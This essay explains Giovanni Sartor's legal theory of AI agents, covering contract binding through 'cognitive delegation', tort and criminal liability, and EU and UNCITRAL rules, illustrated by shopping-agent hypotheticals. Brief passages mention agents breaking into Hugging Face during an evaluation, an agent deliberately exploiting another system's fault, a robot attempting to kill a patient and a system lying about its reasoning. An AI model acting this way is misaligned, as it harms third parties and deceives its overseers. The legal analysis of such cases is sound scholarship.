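# Giovanni Sartor on legal personhood and liability for AI agents

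## The legal problem posed by software that acts for people

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal scholar at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute in Florence. Since the early 2000s he has written about how the law should treat software agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone by making their own choices, without a person reviewing each one. Computer scientists use "agent" for anything that can act autonomously, while lawyers use it for someone who acts on another's behalf. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive automata and the law*, keeps both senses because the programs that interest him act autonomously for a user, by which he means the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts.

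One of the imaginary examples in his article was a virtual tour operator that would talk to a customer through her mobile phone, ask what she needed and propose tickets. Companies now sell something close to it. Meta released a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026), and OpenAI launched its own agents, Dots, later that month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Both products can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

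Suppose a customer in Bologna gives her Dot the login for her supermarket account and tells it to keep the kitchen stocked. (Ordering groceries is one of the tasks on which OpenAI tests its agents.) The Dot finds a discount on olive oil and orders sixty litres. The customer didn't see the offer or choose to accept it, and she learns of the order only when the van arrives. The supermarket received a normal order from a valid account. The legal question is whether she has bought the oil.

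Suppose the same Dot, while comparing prices, sends so many requests to a small delicatessen's website that the site is down all Saturday. The delicatessen, which has no agreement with the customer or OpenAI, loses a day's sales and wants compensation. But the customer gave a harmless instruction, OpenAI may be able to show that its software met every standard then in use, and the Dot owns nothing.

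Several people could be held responsible when software causes harm. In *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) mention the owner, the user, the programmer, the manager of the development team and whoever tested and debugged the software. They then ask what happens if the action can't be traced to any of them. Either the law blames someone who neither intended the harm nor could reasonably have prevented it, or the victim goes uncompensated. Much of the European debate is about how large this accountability gap is.

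### The legal ideas involved

The sale of the oil falls under contract law, which covers obligations people take on by agreement. Agreement depends on what the parties intended, or at least on what each could reasonably take the other to intend, and a party who made a serious mistake or was deceived can sometimes get out of the contract. These concepts of intention, belief and deception developed around dealings between humans, but in the olive oil case no human intended to buy sixty litres.

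The delicatessen's claim belongs to tort law, which makes one person compensate another for harm even where they had no agreement. Liability usually depends on fault, meaning that people must pay for damage they cause intentionally or through lack of due care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even without being at fault, but the victim still has to show that the defendant's activity, or a thing the defendant is responsible for, caused the damage.

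Several rules make people liable for harm caused by someone or something else. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer could not have foreseen it. Civil law countries such as Italy and France have a related rule for things, which makes the custodian liable. The custodian is the person who controls the thing, normally its owner but sometimes a borrower or lessee. Lawmakers can excuse custodians who took proper care or hold them liable regardless. Under product liability, the company that made a product must pay for damage caused by a defect, whether or not it was negligent. The EU has rewritten that rule to cover software.

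All of this requires someone who can owe money, whom the law calls a "person". The word comes from *personae*, the masks of Roman actors, and lawyers borrowed it for the roles people play in legal dealings, such as debtor, owner or plaintiff, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor recount in *AI as Legal Persons*. Human beings are natural persons. Companies and associations are juridical persons, which can own property, make contracts and go to court, though only through the humans who act for them. Not all persons have the same rights and capacities. A company cannot marry and has no data protection rights under EU law. A child is a person but needs a guardian to make contracts for it. Humans and companies share a general ability to acquire economic rights and duties, which is what Novelli and colleagues mean by legal personality (or personhood, used interchangeably) when they use the term without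 qualification. Things lack this ability, so a car that causes a crash cannot owe anyone the cost of repairs.

Sartor's roles only partly match those in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties accordingly. *AI and criminal law*, by the law firm Law & More, explains that a provider under the Act is the firm that builds a system and brings it to market as its own product, while a deployer is whoever uses such a system on their own authority. OpenAI is therefore the provider of Dots, and a supermarket that ran a purchasing agent for its business would be a deployer. Sartor's "user" includes both the supermarket and the woman in Bologna, whom the Act does not count as a deployer because she uses the agent for private, non-professional purposes. His "developer" or "producer", who designs or makes the system, is close to the Act's provider, but a firm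 that commissions a system from someone else and sells it under its own brand is also a provider, even if it wrote none of the code.

The custodian has no counterpart in the Act. The custodian is whoever has control, but control over an agent is divided. The customer chooses the instructions and permissions but cannot see or repair the source code, so Sartor thinks it may be unfair to treat her as custodian where a software fault causes the damage. The Act mostly sets out what firms must do before anything goes wrong (a breach may later serve as evidence of negligence), whereas Sartor's terms are for working out who pays afterwards.

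### Three possible answers

The most conservative answer treats the agent as a tool. This approach has a long history, and the Italian jurist Antonio Cicu was already writing about sales through vending machines in 1901. On this view, whatever the customer's tool produces counts as her own statement, so she has bought the oil. Any liability to the delicatessen in tort falls on her as custodian of a thing, or on OpenAI as the maker of a defective product. The advantage is that no new law is necessary. But treating the order as her statement is a fiction, since she neither wanted nor foresaw it, and tort law may leave the delicatessen with nothing if she was careful and the software had no defect.

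One can also compare the agent to a person who works for someone else. A restaurant's buyer decides for herself what to order, and the restaurant owes the price. If she carelessly damages a supplier's van on the job, the restaurant pays for that too, through vicarious liability. If the Dot were treated the same way, it would matter legally what it was trying to achieve, what information it had, and whether the supermarket could see that it was making a mistake. The rights and duties would still fall on the customer. Critics of this approach object to attributing intentions and beliefs to a program. The comparison is also imperfect because a human sales representative can be personally liable and a program cannot, so Sartor himself warns against automatically applying every rule about sales representatives to software.

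The remaining option is to make the agent a legal person. The Dot would buy the oil in its own name, with money its user had set aside for it, and the delicatessen would sue the Dot. The European Parliament suggested a version of this idea for advanced robots in a 2017 resolution. In Sartor's view, a program need not be a person to make binding contracts for someone. It could create rights and duties for its user while holding none itself. Personhood would mainly change whose money is at stake. If the law kept the Dot's assets wholly separate from its user's, she could lose only what she had paid in, which would protect her more than the delicatessen.

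Sartor holds that a software agent resembles a representative or employee. In his view, its acts bind the user because the user chose to entrust it with decisions ("cognitive delegation"), and its apparent intentions and beliefs help determine the user's legal obligations. In 2009 he thought legal personhood for agents was neither necessary nor advisable for the time being. In later work with co-authors, he has treated whether they should have some limited legal status as an open question, one whose answer may differ between kinds of system.

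### Sartor's writings on the subject

The idea of delegation goes back at least to a 2003 paper by Sartor alone, which he cites for it in the 2009 article. *The law of electronic agents* (Bing and Sartor, 2003) collected the legal contributions to ALFEBIITE, a research project on ethical behaviour among participants in online information markets. Sartor's co-author, Jon Bing, was a Norwegian scholar of law and computing. In a 2006 working paper, also titled *Cognitive automata and the law*, Sartor argued that the law may recognise an agent's capacity to act as its user's representative. The 2009 article, which he also wrote alone, is the fullest statement of the theory. It covers contracts, torts and personality in turn, with shorter passages on consumer protection, intellectual property, privacy and access to information.

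Harm became central in Sartor's work on air traffic management, which he did with a team in the ALIAS project (Addressing the Liability Impact of Automated Systems). In *Liability and automation* (2013), Giuseppe Contissa, Migle Laukyte, Sartor, Hanna Schebesta, Anna Masutti, Paola Lanzi, Patrizia Marti and Paola Tomasello examined how to divide liability among the many participants in a highly automated organisation. They tested their method on real accidents and on an invented case with an unmanned aircraft. All of them except Masutti also wrote *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM* (2013), which uses diagrams of legal arguments to make liability rules intelligible to engineers and software developers as well as lawyers. An air traffic system is very different from a personal shopping agent, but it raises the same difficulty as the delicatessen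 example, because many people had a hand in the system and it may be hard to say whose contribution counts.

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) discusses the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that made random purchases on the deep web, the part of the internet that ordinary search engines do not reach. Its purchases included illegal drugs. A human who knowingly did the same would have committed a crime. Lagioia and Sartor ask what the law should do when a system commits such an act and no human planned, foresaw or directed it. Compensation under civil law may still be available, but there is nobody to convict.

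Sartor wrote the two main works on personhood with Claudio Novelli, whose doctoral thesis, *AI and Legal Personhood* (2022), he co-supervised. Giorgio Bongiovanni, also of Bologna, was the third author of their article on legal personality, which appeared online in December 2021 and in the journal *Jurisprudence* in 2022. The three do not say which AI systems, if any, deserve to become persons, because they think the debate is too confused for that. They try first to clarify what legal personality consists of and what sort of reasons could support it.

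*AI as Legal Persons* is a critical review of the literature since the late 1970s. One version is by Novelli, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Sartor. Another, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2024), adds the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, whose approach Sartor had cited in 2009 as contrary to his own. Teubner based the agency of machines on communication and on what society presumes about them, whereas Sartor based it on their ability to pursue goals. The four-author version puts more weight on whether AI systems actually take part in what it calls socio-digital institutions, which sounds more like Teubner's approach than Sartor's in 2009. Only the 2003 paper and the works of 2006 and 2009 are Sartor's alone, so the later arguments about personhood are evidence of what he was willing to put his name to, but less certainly of what he would have written by himself.

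## Why an agent's acts bind its user

If the customer in Bologna owes the supermarket for sixty litres of olive oil she never decided to buy, Sartor thinks it is because she decided to let the agent choose. His argument starts with whether it makes sense to say that a program wants or believes anything. Lawyers who think it makes no sense have two options. They could remove intention and belief from the law altogether, which would clash with most people's sense of justice. Or they could keep those concepts for humans and write separate rules for machines, based only on outward behaviour, but then similar situations would get different legal answers. Sartor dislikes both options and proposes instead to define the concepts loosely enough that some programs fall under them.

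### Three ways of predicting behaviour

Sartor takes his framework from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three "stances" from which people explain and predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, they use the laws of nature. For example, gravity accelerates a falling stone by about 10 metres per second every second, so a stone dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa is falling at about 5 metres per second after half a second. In principle this method works for anything, including a computer, but only for someone who knows the physical state of every relevant part.

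From the design stance, people assume that a thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Someone who presses the button on a lighter expects a spark without knowing any physics. The prediction fails if the design is flawed or the thing is broken, and then people have to look at its parts.

To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly. People normally take this stance towards each other. Sartor borrows Dennett's example of a chess computer. A player facing IBM's Deep Blue could not calculate the electrical state of its circuits, and knowing that its designers wanted it to play well would not help much. But the player could assume that it was trying to win and would take any piece left undefended. Sartor thinks anyone dealing with a software agent is in the same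 position. The supermarket can't see the Dot's code and would have no time to study it, so it treats the order as coming from something that wants olive oil.

The stance also works for organisations. People predict what Microsoft will do from its aims and information, without knowing which employees have them. In an online shop, the managers may know the strategy but not the prices, while the software has the details of each order but not the strategy. No single part has all the information, yet people can say that the shop knows what it has agreed to sell.

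Sartor applies the intentional stance broadly. He is willing to say that a plant producing toxins "knows" a parasite is attacking it. This makes the stance easy to extend to software, but if even plants can know things, it isn't obvious why a program's knowledge should affect anybody's contract. Sartor needs the further idea of delegation to explain why some of the mental states attributed this way matter legally.

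### What a program's beliefs are

On one reading, the claim that a program has a cognitive state, such as a belief or a goal, only interprets its behaviour. A chess program "wants" to take a rook if assuming so helps to predict its moves. Anyone who attributes goals to a draughts program that calculates its moves must then also attribute them to a program that always makes the same moves by looking up each position in an enormous table.

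On the other reading, a cognitive state is something inside the system. An internal state counts as a belief about a situation if the system enters it because the situation exists, and if it helps the system respond appropriately. Sartor gives the example of a web shop that stores the name a buyer types in. The stored name normally matches the person ordering and lets the shop deal with the right customer, so the shop "believes" that this is the buyer's name. Somebody who types a false name has deceived it. Sartor notes that jurists in most countries were reluctant to reason this way, and legislatures had to pass special laws on computer fraud.

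Similarly, a system has a goal if some internal state makes it tend towards a result and it drops or changes that state once it reaches that result. For example, an agent might hold a description of some goods in its task queue, keep looking until it has bought them, and then delete the description.

Sartor thinks the law can use both readings. Both usually apply, because a system tends to behave as if it had a goal when something inside it plays that role. They also suit different legal questions. Courts sometimes need to know what the other party took the agent to intend, which depends on interpreting the agent's behaviour. At other times they need to know whether the agent really had the belief its behaviour suggested, and then someone may have to inspect the agent. Inspection is easy when the belief is a line in a database. A neural network may have no such line, and a court might have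 to rely on behaviour and whatever records the system kept.

One objection is that the law looks only at behaviour, since no judge can see into another mind. Sartor replies that this confuses the evidence with what it is evidence for. A judge who learns that the accused bought a gun may infer an intention to kill, and that intention matters even though nobody observed it directly.

When Sartor attributes beliefs to machines, the legal effects he has in mind all fall on people and companies. Others worry that such attributions put machines on a level with humans, but saying that an agent made a mistake may release its user from a contract without giving the agent any interests of its own. Sartor treats whether some future machine might deserve moral respect as a separate issue.

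The hardest objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held that genuine mental states must be conscious, or at least capable of becoming so. Sartor answers that we would then have to give up the intentional stance for everything non-human, unless we trivialised the idea of consciousness. He distinguishes having goals and beliefs in the thin sense from being able to see oneself as having them. He grants that ability to humans and their organisations but not to software agents.

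I don't think this refutes Searle, who could accept that the stance is useful and still deny that the program believes anything.

Sartor, however, says he is offering only "rather superficial considerations" that lawyers can use without first agreeing on a theory of mind.

### Delegating the decision

Some jurists have tried to explain contracts made by software in terms of the user's foresight. The Italian jurist Giusella Finocchiaro, as Sartor reads her, held that the user foresaw the agent's behaviour, or could or should have foreseen it. Sartor objects that often neither the user nor the programmer can predict what an agent will agree to. Even when they can, requiring them to do so would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because people use agents to avoid working everything out themselves.

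Sartor's own explanation is cognitive delegation. The user intends to entrust the agent with forming certain contracts in the user's name, and lets other people see this. The user really has that intention, and it is enough to make the contracts binding. The customer in Bologna is therefore bound when her Dot buys olive oil to keep the kitchen stocked, though she never thought about olive oil.

A shopkeeper who uses a computer to work out prices also delegates some thinking, but he then adopts the result as his own. If the software gets a price wrong, the shopkeeper makes a mistake too, and the law can deal with his mistake in the usual way. A software agent, however, may make a contract that no human ever considered. Under the 2005 UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, such a contract is not invalid merely because no natural person reviewed what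 the automated system did. This rule does not cover what happens if the system got something wrong.

An agent's declaration binds its user only if the agent reasonably appears to the other party to be acting within the task the user gave it. Contract law looks at appearances because it protects reliance, meaning that people can act on a reasonable reading of what someone else intends even if that reading turns out to be wrong. Sartor applies this to software. If an agent accepts an offer, its user can't escape the contract by saying that she had no such intention. But the other party can't hold her to a meaning that he knew the agent did not intend. In Sartor's example, an agent sends the words of an offer only because somebody asked it to forward them. If the recipient knows this, or should, there is no contract.

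On this view, the supermarket has a good case, because some households stock up when there is a discount. The customer would have to show that sixty litres was so odd that the supermarket should have realised the Dot had gone beyond its task or made a mistake.

### The gold ring and the trading agent

Sartor tests the theory with an example of a mistake. A seller uses an agent to sell old jewellery online at prices based on weight, age and material. The agent relies on a database prepared by an expert, who has wrongly listed a gold ring as silver with a gold coating. The agent offers the ring for 20 euros, a suitable price for silver, and a buyer accepts. However, the photograph on the website clearly shows the words "solid gold 18 K".

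If only the messages count, there was an offer and an acceptance, so the buyer gets a gold ring for 20 euros. But if the agent can be mistaken, then it set the price on the false belief that the ring was silver, and the buyer could see the error from the photograph. Legal systems generally let a human seller out of a contract in those circumstances, and Sartor would do the same here. The seller would be bound if the photograph had shown no marking and nothing else had revealed the error.

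The approach also covers deceit. If the buyer had planted the false entry in the database, the question would be whether he had misled the agent, because the agent set the price. For any term the seller had fixed personally, it would be whether he had misled the seller. Sartor thinks a rule based only on messages would encourage people to trick agents into sending the messages they wanted.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because a human made the original error. Someone who regards the agent as a tool could reach the same result by saying that the expert was mistaken on the seller's behalf, without attributing any belief to software. The tool view would be harder to defend if the agent itself had examined the ring's photograph and misread it. No human would then have believed the ring was silver, so one would have to say either that there was no mistake or that the agent made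 it.

In Sartor's other example, an agent trades shares in an online financial market without contacting its user. Under Italian law, a contract is concluded when the acceptance reaches the person who made the offer. If the agent were only a means of communication, its purchase would not be complete until the acceptance reached the user or the user's own computer system, and until then the agent could not resell the shares. Sartor would treat the agent like a human representative, so the acceptance would only have to reach the agent. This solution is practical, but someone who holds the tool view could probably get the same result by treating the agent as an address where the user has chosen to receive messages.

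### Tool or delegate

The UN working group on electronic contracts rejected the comparison with a sales agent. In a passage that Sartor quotes, it reasoned that whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results, since "the tool has no independent volition of its own". The group did acknowledge that an electronic agent can initiate and respond to dealings without further attention from its user. Sartor considers his view compatible with the passage, and on both accounts the main result is the same, that the user bears the rights and duties. The reasons are harder to reconcile, because Sartor says that an agent can intend to sell a ring, while the working group denied that it has any will.

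In *Law and software agents* (2020), Emad Abdel Rahim Dahiyat of the United Arab Emirates University groups Sartor with those who see agents as mere communication tools. He cites the 2009 article for the point that users are bound because they chose to delegate, then says that treating agents as tools seems to give them no intent or other cognitive attributes. That description doesn't fit Sartor's view, which attributes beliefs and intentions to agents and expressly rejects the idea that they only transmit their users' contracts.

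Another of Dahiyat's criticisms does apply. He thinks it is too harsh to make users answer for everything an agent does, including malfunctions and actions they could not have foreseen. Sartor makes an exception when the other party could recognise the mistake, but Dahiyat points out that online merchants offer large discounts so often that people have little reason to suspect a mistake. A ring at 20 euros may look like a bargain. Dahiyat would treat simple agents as tools. For more autonomous ones he suggests, among other things, telling users about a contract while it is being concluded or shortly afterwards, and giving them a short time to correct errors. This would help the customer in the oil example but create some uncertainty for the supermarket.

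The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) returned to the subject in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can adopt as legislation. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality" and avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case they suggest otherwise. Under the Model Law, an automated system's action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

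An optional article limits the rule. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For the ring, this probably gives the same answer as Sartor's approach, because the seller could not have expected to offer gold at the price of silver and the photograph should have alerted the buyer. But if the seller had known that the database was full of errors and used it anyway, the offer would have been foreseeable and the article would not protect the seller. On Sartor's view the agent would still have made a recognisable mistake, although a national court might have less sympathy for a careless seller.

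While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a separate rule on states of mind. One suggestion was to infer what a person intended or knew from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The commission left the matter to judges instead. The Model Law therefore doesn't directly address the case in which only the agent misread the photograph, though the optional article might still protect the seller.

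European proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly use the same vocabulary. In 2025 the European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for legal reform, published model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules treat assistants as tools rather than agents, according to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). Under them, suppliers must let consumers confirm or object to transactions, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. If the rules were law, the customer in Bologna could argue that sixty litres of oil fell outside those expectations.

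At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also doubted that the approach differs from agency theory, since the rules give assistants several agent-like features. Her doubt seems justified as far as results go. The user is normally bound without having approved the particular contract, as Sartor argued, and an exception covers some of the cases he would treat as mistakes. The approaches differ in that the European Law Institute measures the assistant's behaviour against reasonable expectations, while Sartor also asks what the agent believed.

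*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording that businesses could use in contracts with each other before any legislation exists. It is a working draft of May 2026, prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL, and the European Law Institute has not adopted it. The draft gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and the choice could decide who keeps the ring if both parties were dealers. One definition covers actions outside the purposes or parameters set in the contract between them. Selling jewellery priced by material might well fall within those, so the seller could lose. Another depends on what the parties could reasonably expect, which favours the seller. The third covers departures from the parameters or objectives that the system's user had set. The dealers could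 argue either way under that definition, because the agent followed its instructions to price by material but got the material wrong.

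## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

The delicatessen whose website went down on Saturday can rely only on tort law. When a thing causes damage, lawyers usually look first at whoever had custody of it.

### Custody and the cheapest preventer

Sartor points out that several parties may each "own" part of a software agent. One company may hold the patent on its technology, another the copyright in its code and a third the rights in a database it consults. The user controls only the particular combination of these parts, so holding the user liable as custodian targets the wrong person when the code is at fault. Sartor sees two solutions: the law could extend custody to producers, designers and developers, a direction French law has taken, or it could leave such faults to product liability and consumer protection law.

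Custodians could be liable only for careless control, or liable regardless of care. Under the first rule, many victims would get nothing, because agents act beyond their users' control and in ways their users can't foresee. Everyone on the internet would bear the risk of other people's agents. Users would also have little reason to be careful, because careless control is hard to prove. The second rule would protect victims, but the customer in Bologna could owe any amount for harm she had no means of preventing.

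Sartor softens this with a test from the economic analysis of law, which puts the loss on whoever could most cheaply have prevented it or insured against it. Depending on the problem, that may be the developer, the owner or the user. In the delicatessen's case it is probably OpenAI, which could make a single change for all its users to limit how many requests a Dot sends to one website. It would be the customer if she had told her Dot to check the price of ham every second. If the website crashes under traffic that any shop should expect, the delicatessen's carelessness could reduce its claim.

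### The message that crashed a computer

Sartor thinks an agent raises much the same problems as any complicated machine until a court has to decide what the agent caused. In his example, an agent sends another computer system the message "price offered Euro 75". The receiving system has a fault, and the message makes it crash. It would not have crashed without the message, but on one common view of causation, an act causes only its normal effects. Computers don't normally crash when they receive an offer of 75 euros, so on that view the agent's user owes nothing.

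Suppose instead that the agent knew about the fault and sent the same message to cause the crash. If only outward behaviour counts, the user again owes nothing, and people could build agents that find weaknesses in other systems and exploit them with harmless-looking messages, without being liable. Sartor concludes that the law must treat the two cases differently. Since they differ only in why the agent sent the message, the agent's cognitive state has to affect what its user owes.

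Under Sartor's rule, the user pays for harm that the agent intended, foresaw as an effect of its action, or should have foreseen and avoided, given the care that its activity requires. The agent itself owes nothing. He compares the user's liability to an employer's vicarious liability, which does not require the employer to have foreseen the employee's wrong.

Someone who regards agents as tools could reach the same result in the second case by blaming whoever built or released an agent that attacks other systems, but only if somebody chose this behaviour or should have expected it. If the agent developed the behaviour without anyone intending or foreseeing it, Sartor's rule gives the victim a claim that the tool view may not.

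The rule is harder to reconcile with the cheapest-preventer test. Sartor argues that they agree, because a user could easily have prevented an agent's deliberate harm by constraining its behaviour. This is plausible for a program whose goals the user can set, but the customer in Bologna can't change how OpenAI trained her Dot, although she can withdraw its permissions. Careless agents raise a similar problem. Sartor treats them as faulty devices and makes their users pay, yet he is reluctant to hold users liable for faults in the code, and an agent's carelessness will often be a fault of that kind. One solution would be for the victim to claim from the user, who could then recover the money from the developer, but Sartor doesn't spell this out in 2009.

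The problem does not arise when one company is both developer and user, as in the suit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI built AI without adequate safeguards, which made it foreseeable that its agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as they did in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sartor did not apply his rule to this case himself, but it would make OpenAI liable for the damage to Hugging Face if the agents broke in deliberately, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

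If the agent took all the care its activity required, the user owes nothing, unless the law would have held the user strictly liable for doing the same thing personally. The owner of the computer that crashed after an innocent message therefore bears the loss. The delicatessen also bears its own loss if the Dot sent requests at a pace most shops' websites can handle and had no warning of trouble. Sartor reasons that such an agent has worked perfectly well, so its owner has no fault to answer for.

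His rule thus closes only part of the accountability gap. A victim can recover damages when the agent was careless and no human was, but not when neither the agent nor any human was careless. People harmed by a careful human usually can't recover damages either. The rule also depends on a standard of care for software, and Sartor doesn't say whether courts should compare a Dot with a careful human shopper or with other shopping agents.

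### Liability follows the task

Sartor's employee comparison works best with one user and one agent. In air traffic control, pilots, controllers, managers and automated systems all contribute to the same flight. Contissa adopted the comparison in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management* (2011), but added that when people and machines act as a unit, it may be impossible to say that either acted alone. He and Sartor then studied such arrangements as socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations and machines work together.

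Contissa and Sartor start from the premise that liability is connected to responsibility for a task, most recently in *Liability and automation in socio-technical systems* (2025). Because automation redistributes tasks between people and machines, it also redistributes liability. In a 2018 article on autonomous cars, Contissa and colleagues applied this to the user and the manufacturer, whose shares of liability change with the level of automation.

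In *Liabilities and automation in aviation*, Contissa, Sartor and colleagues (2012) divide the many possible defendants in aviation into individuals and organisations. Pilots, controllers and managers are liable only for fault, though they can go to prison for it. Their employers usually pay the compensation. Airlines are strictly liable to passengers up to a limit, and are also liable for the faults of their pilots and managers. Manufacturers are liable for defective products, maintenance firms for negligence, and bodies that set technical standards apparently only for recklessness. An airline that has compensated its passengers may then recover the money from, for example, the manufacturer. The 2009 account lacked this right of recourse, which lets victims claim from an obvious defendant and leaves experts to argue later about whose fault it was.

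The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, shows that several parties can be liable for one accident. An air traffic controller and an automatic collision-avoidance system had given conflicting instructions. A Swiss court convicted several managers of Skyguide, the company controlling the airspace, partly because they had for years tolerated leaving one controller to run two workstations on quiet nights. A court in Barcelona ordered the two manufacturers of the avoidance system to pay about $10.5 million over the deaths of 30 people. In its view, the pilot's guide had not made clear that the system's advice took priority over the controller's.

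The Legal Case is a method for finding such problems before the accident, although investigators can also use it afterwards. As Contissa and colleagues described it in 2013, a lawyer works through four steps with engineers and specialists in human error:

1. They establish which tasks the machine performs and how it could fail. They include "latent" conditions, such as poor maintenance, which may go unnoticed for a long time before contributing to an accident.
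2. They link each possible failure to the people or companies that might be liable, and test each claim with a diagram of arguments and counterarguments. A manufacturer might reply, for instance, that its design was state of the art or met the official standards, though meeting the standards is not enough by itself.
3. They propose changes to the design or the legal arrangements that would make the risks acceptable to everyone involved.
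4. They report the results to whoever decides about the system.

In the 2012 paper, Contissa and colleagues had already applied this kind of analysis to an invented accident. A cargo drone loses its link to the remote pilot, who reports the problem. Air traffic controllers move other aircraft out of the way, and the drone lands itself but fails to slow down and hits an airport building. The pilot and the controllers did what they should have done, so they are probably not liable. The manufacturer may have to pay if the drone had a defect that the buyer didn't know about, and the maintenance firm may have to pay if it did its work badly. If nobody can find a specific cause, such as a defect, the company in control of the drone pays under the rules on dangerous activities.

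Here the airport gets its money even if nobody was careless. This is consistent with the 2009 rule, which made an exception for strict liability. But the exception is of little use to the delicatessen, because comparing grocery prices is not a dangerous activity.

### When an agent commits a crime

Most crimes require a prohibited act and a guilty mind, and the offender must be able to respond to reasons. Lagioia and Sartor ask whether an AI system could meet these conditions. Their test case is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that artists gave a budget of $100 in Bitcoin in 2014 and had make one purchase a week. It bought fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills, among other things, and the artists exhibited them. Swiss prosecutors seized the bot and the pills. They dropped the case three months later, concluding that the public interest in the questions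 the artwork raised justified exhibiting the drugs.

A bot that chooses at random hardly intends to buy drugs, so Lagioia and Sartor consider other versions of the case. If the artists had meant the bot to buy drugs, they would be guilty, and a simple bot would be only their instrument. If they had carelessly released it into a market full of illegal goods, they would be guilty only of offences that cover recklessness or negligence. If they had planned to buy drugs and the bot had also bought weapons, they could be liable for the weapons too, provided that purchase was a probable consequence of the plan. But if they had neither intended the purchase nor been reckless, there might be nobody to convict, even if a more sophisticated bot had known what it was buying.

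Lagioia and Sartor think some systems could have the equivalent of a guilty mind, because they represent the relevant facts, predict the results of different actions and use those predictions to choose a plan. Proving a guilty mind would be difficult, especially with neural networks, and a system that reports on its own reasoning might lie. Courts could instead presume, as they often do with humans, that the system intended the likely consequences of what it knowingly did.

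Lagioia and Sartor compare AI systems' ability to respond to reasons with that of psychopaths, who may understand that a crime leads to punishment without feeling that it is wrong. The law generally holds psychopaths responsible, so Lagioia and Sartor don't require moral feeling from machines. The comparison is limited because a psychopath already wants to stay out of prison, whereas a fine affects a program's choices only if the program has goals that losing money would hinder.

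They also explain why compensation is not enough:

- Nobody can sue over the ecstasy pills, because the purchase caused no one a financial loss.
- Fraud may still pay if most of it goes undetected and the user only has to reimburse the victims who find out.
- There is nothing to compensate if an attempt fails. In their example, a medical robot tries to kill a patient whose treatment is expensive, and a nurse notices in time.

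Lagioia and Sartor would keep humans in control of tasks that may involve intentionally harming people, such as guarding property, but they think preventing all crimes this way would rule out too much useful automation. They would therefore extend criminal liability for the humans involved. A user who knew that a system might commit a certain kind of crime could be guilty even without foreseeing the particular offence. Developers or users might also be liable for failing to build legal constraints into the system's decisions. Lagioia and Sartor consider punishing the system itself possible in principle but, under present circumstances, "certainly unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative". Fining the user more than the value of the damage might work as well, especially if the user deducted the fine from the money the system was trying to maximise. Any of these changes might need legislation,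 because nobody can be guilty of a crime that the law has not defined.

### European proposals and EU law

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The group's position was partly close to Sartor's. It recommended that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be liable for it as they would be for the helper. It also proposed a standard of care, which Sartor had left open. Courts would expect the technology to do as well as a human until machines outperform humans, and would then compare it with other available machines.

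The group wanted operators to pay regardless of fault when their technology operates outside private spaces and can typically cause serious harm, as drones can. If there were several operators, the one with more control over the risk would pay, and this could be the company that continuously updates and supports the system. A shopping agent would probably not be dangerous enough for this rule.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products, including AI software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it. Manufacturers remain liable for defects caused by their own updates, but they can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge.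 The expert group had wanted to abolish that defence. OpenAI brought Dots to the European Economic Area a week before the cut-off, so a court may have to decide whether a later update counts as a new product.

The directive doesn't help the delicatessen in any case, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not businesses for lost sales. The delicatessen's claim still falls under national tort law.

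In the table, the last two rows assume that no human was at fault.

| What went wrong | Sartor's 2009 account | 2019 expert group | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design fault | Usually the developer, as cheapest preventer; the user if the fault made the agent careless | The producer | The manufacturer |
| User error | The user | The user, for breach of a duty of care | Nobody, unless the product was also defective |
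| Deliberate harm by the agent | The user | The user, as for a human helper; the operator regardless of fault if the technology is dangerous | The manufacturer, if the behaviour amounts to a defect |
| Harm although the agent took due care | Nobody, unless strict liability applies | Nobody, unless the technology is dangerous; then the operator | Nobody, unless the product was defective |

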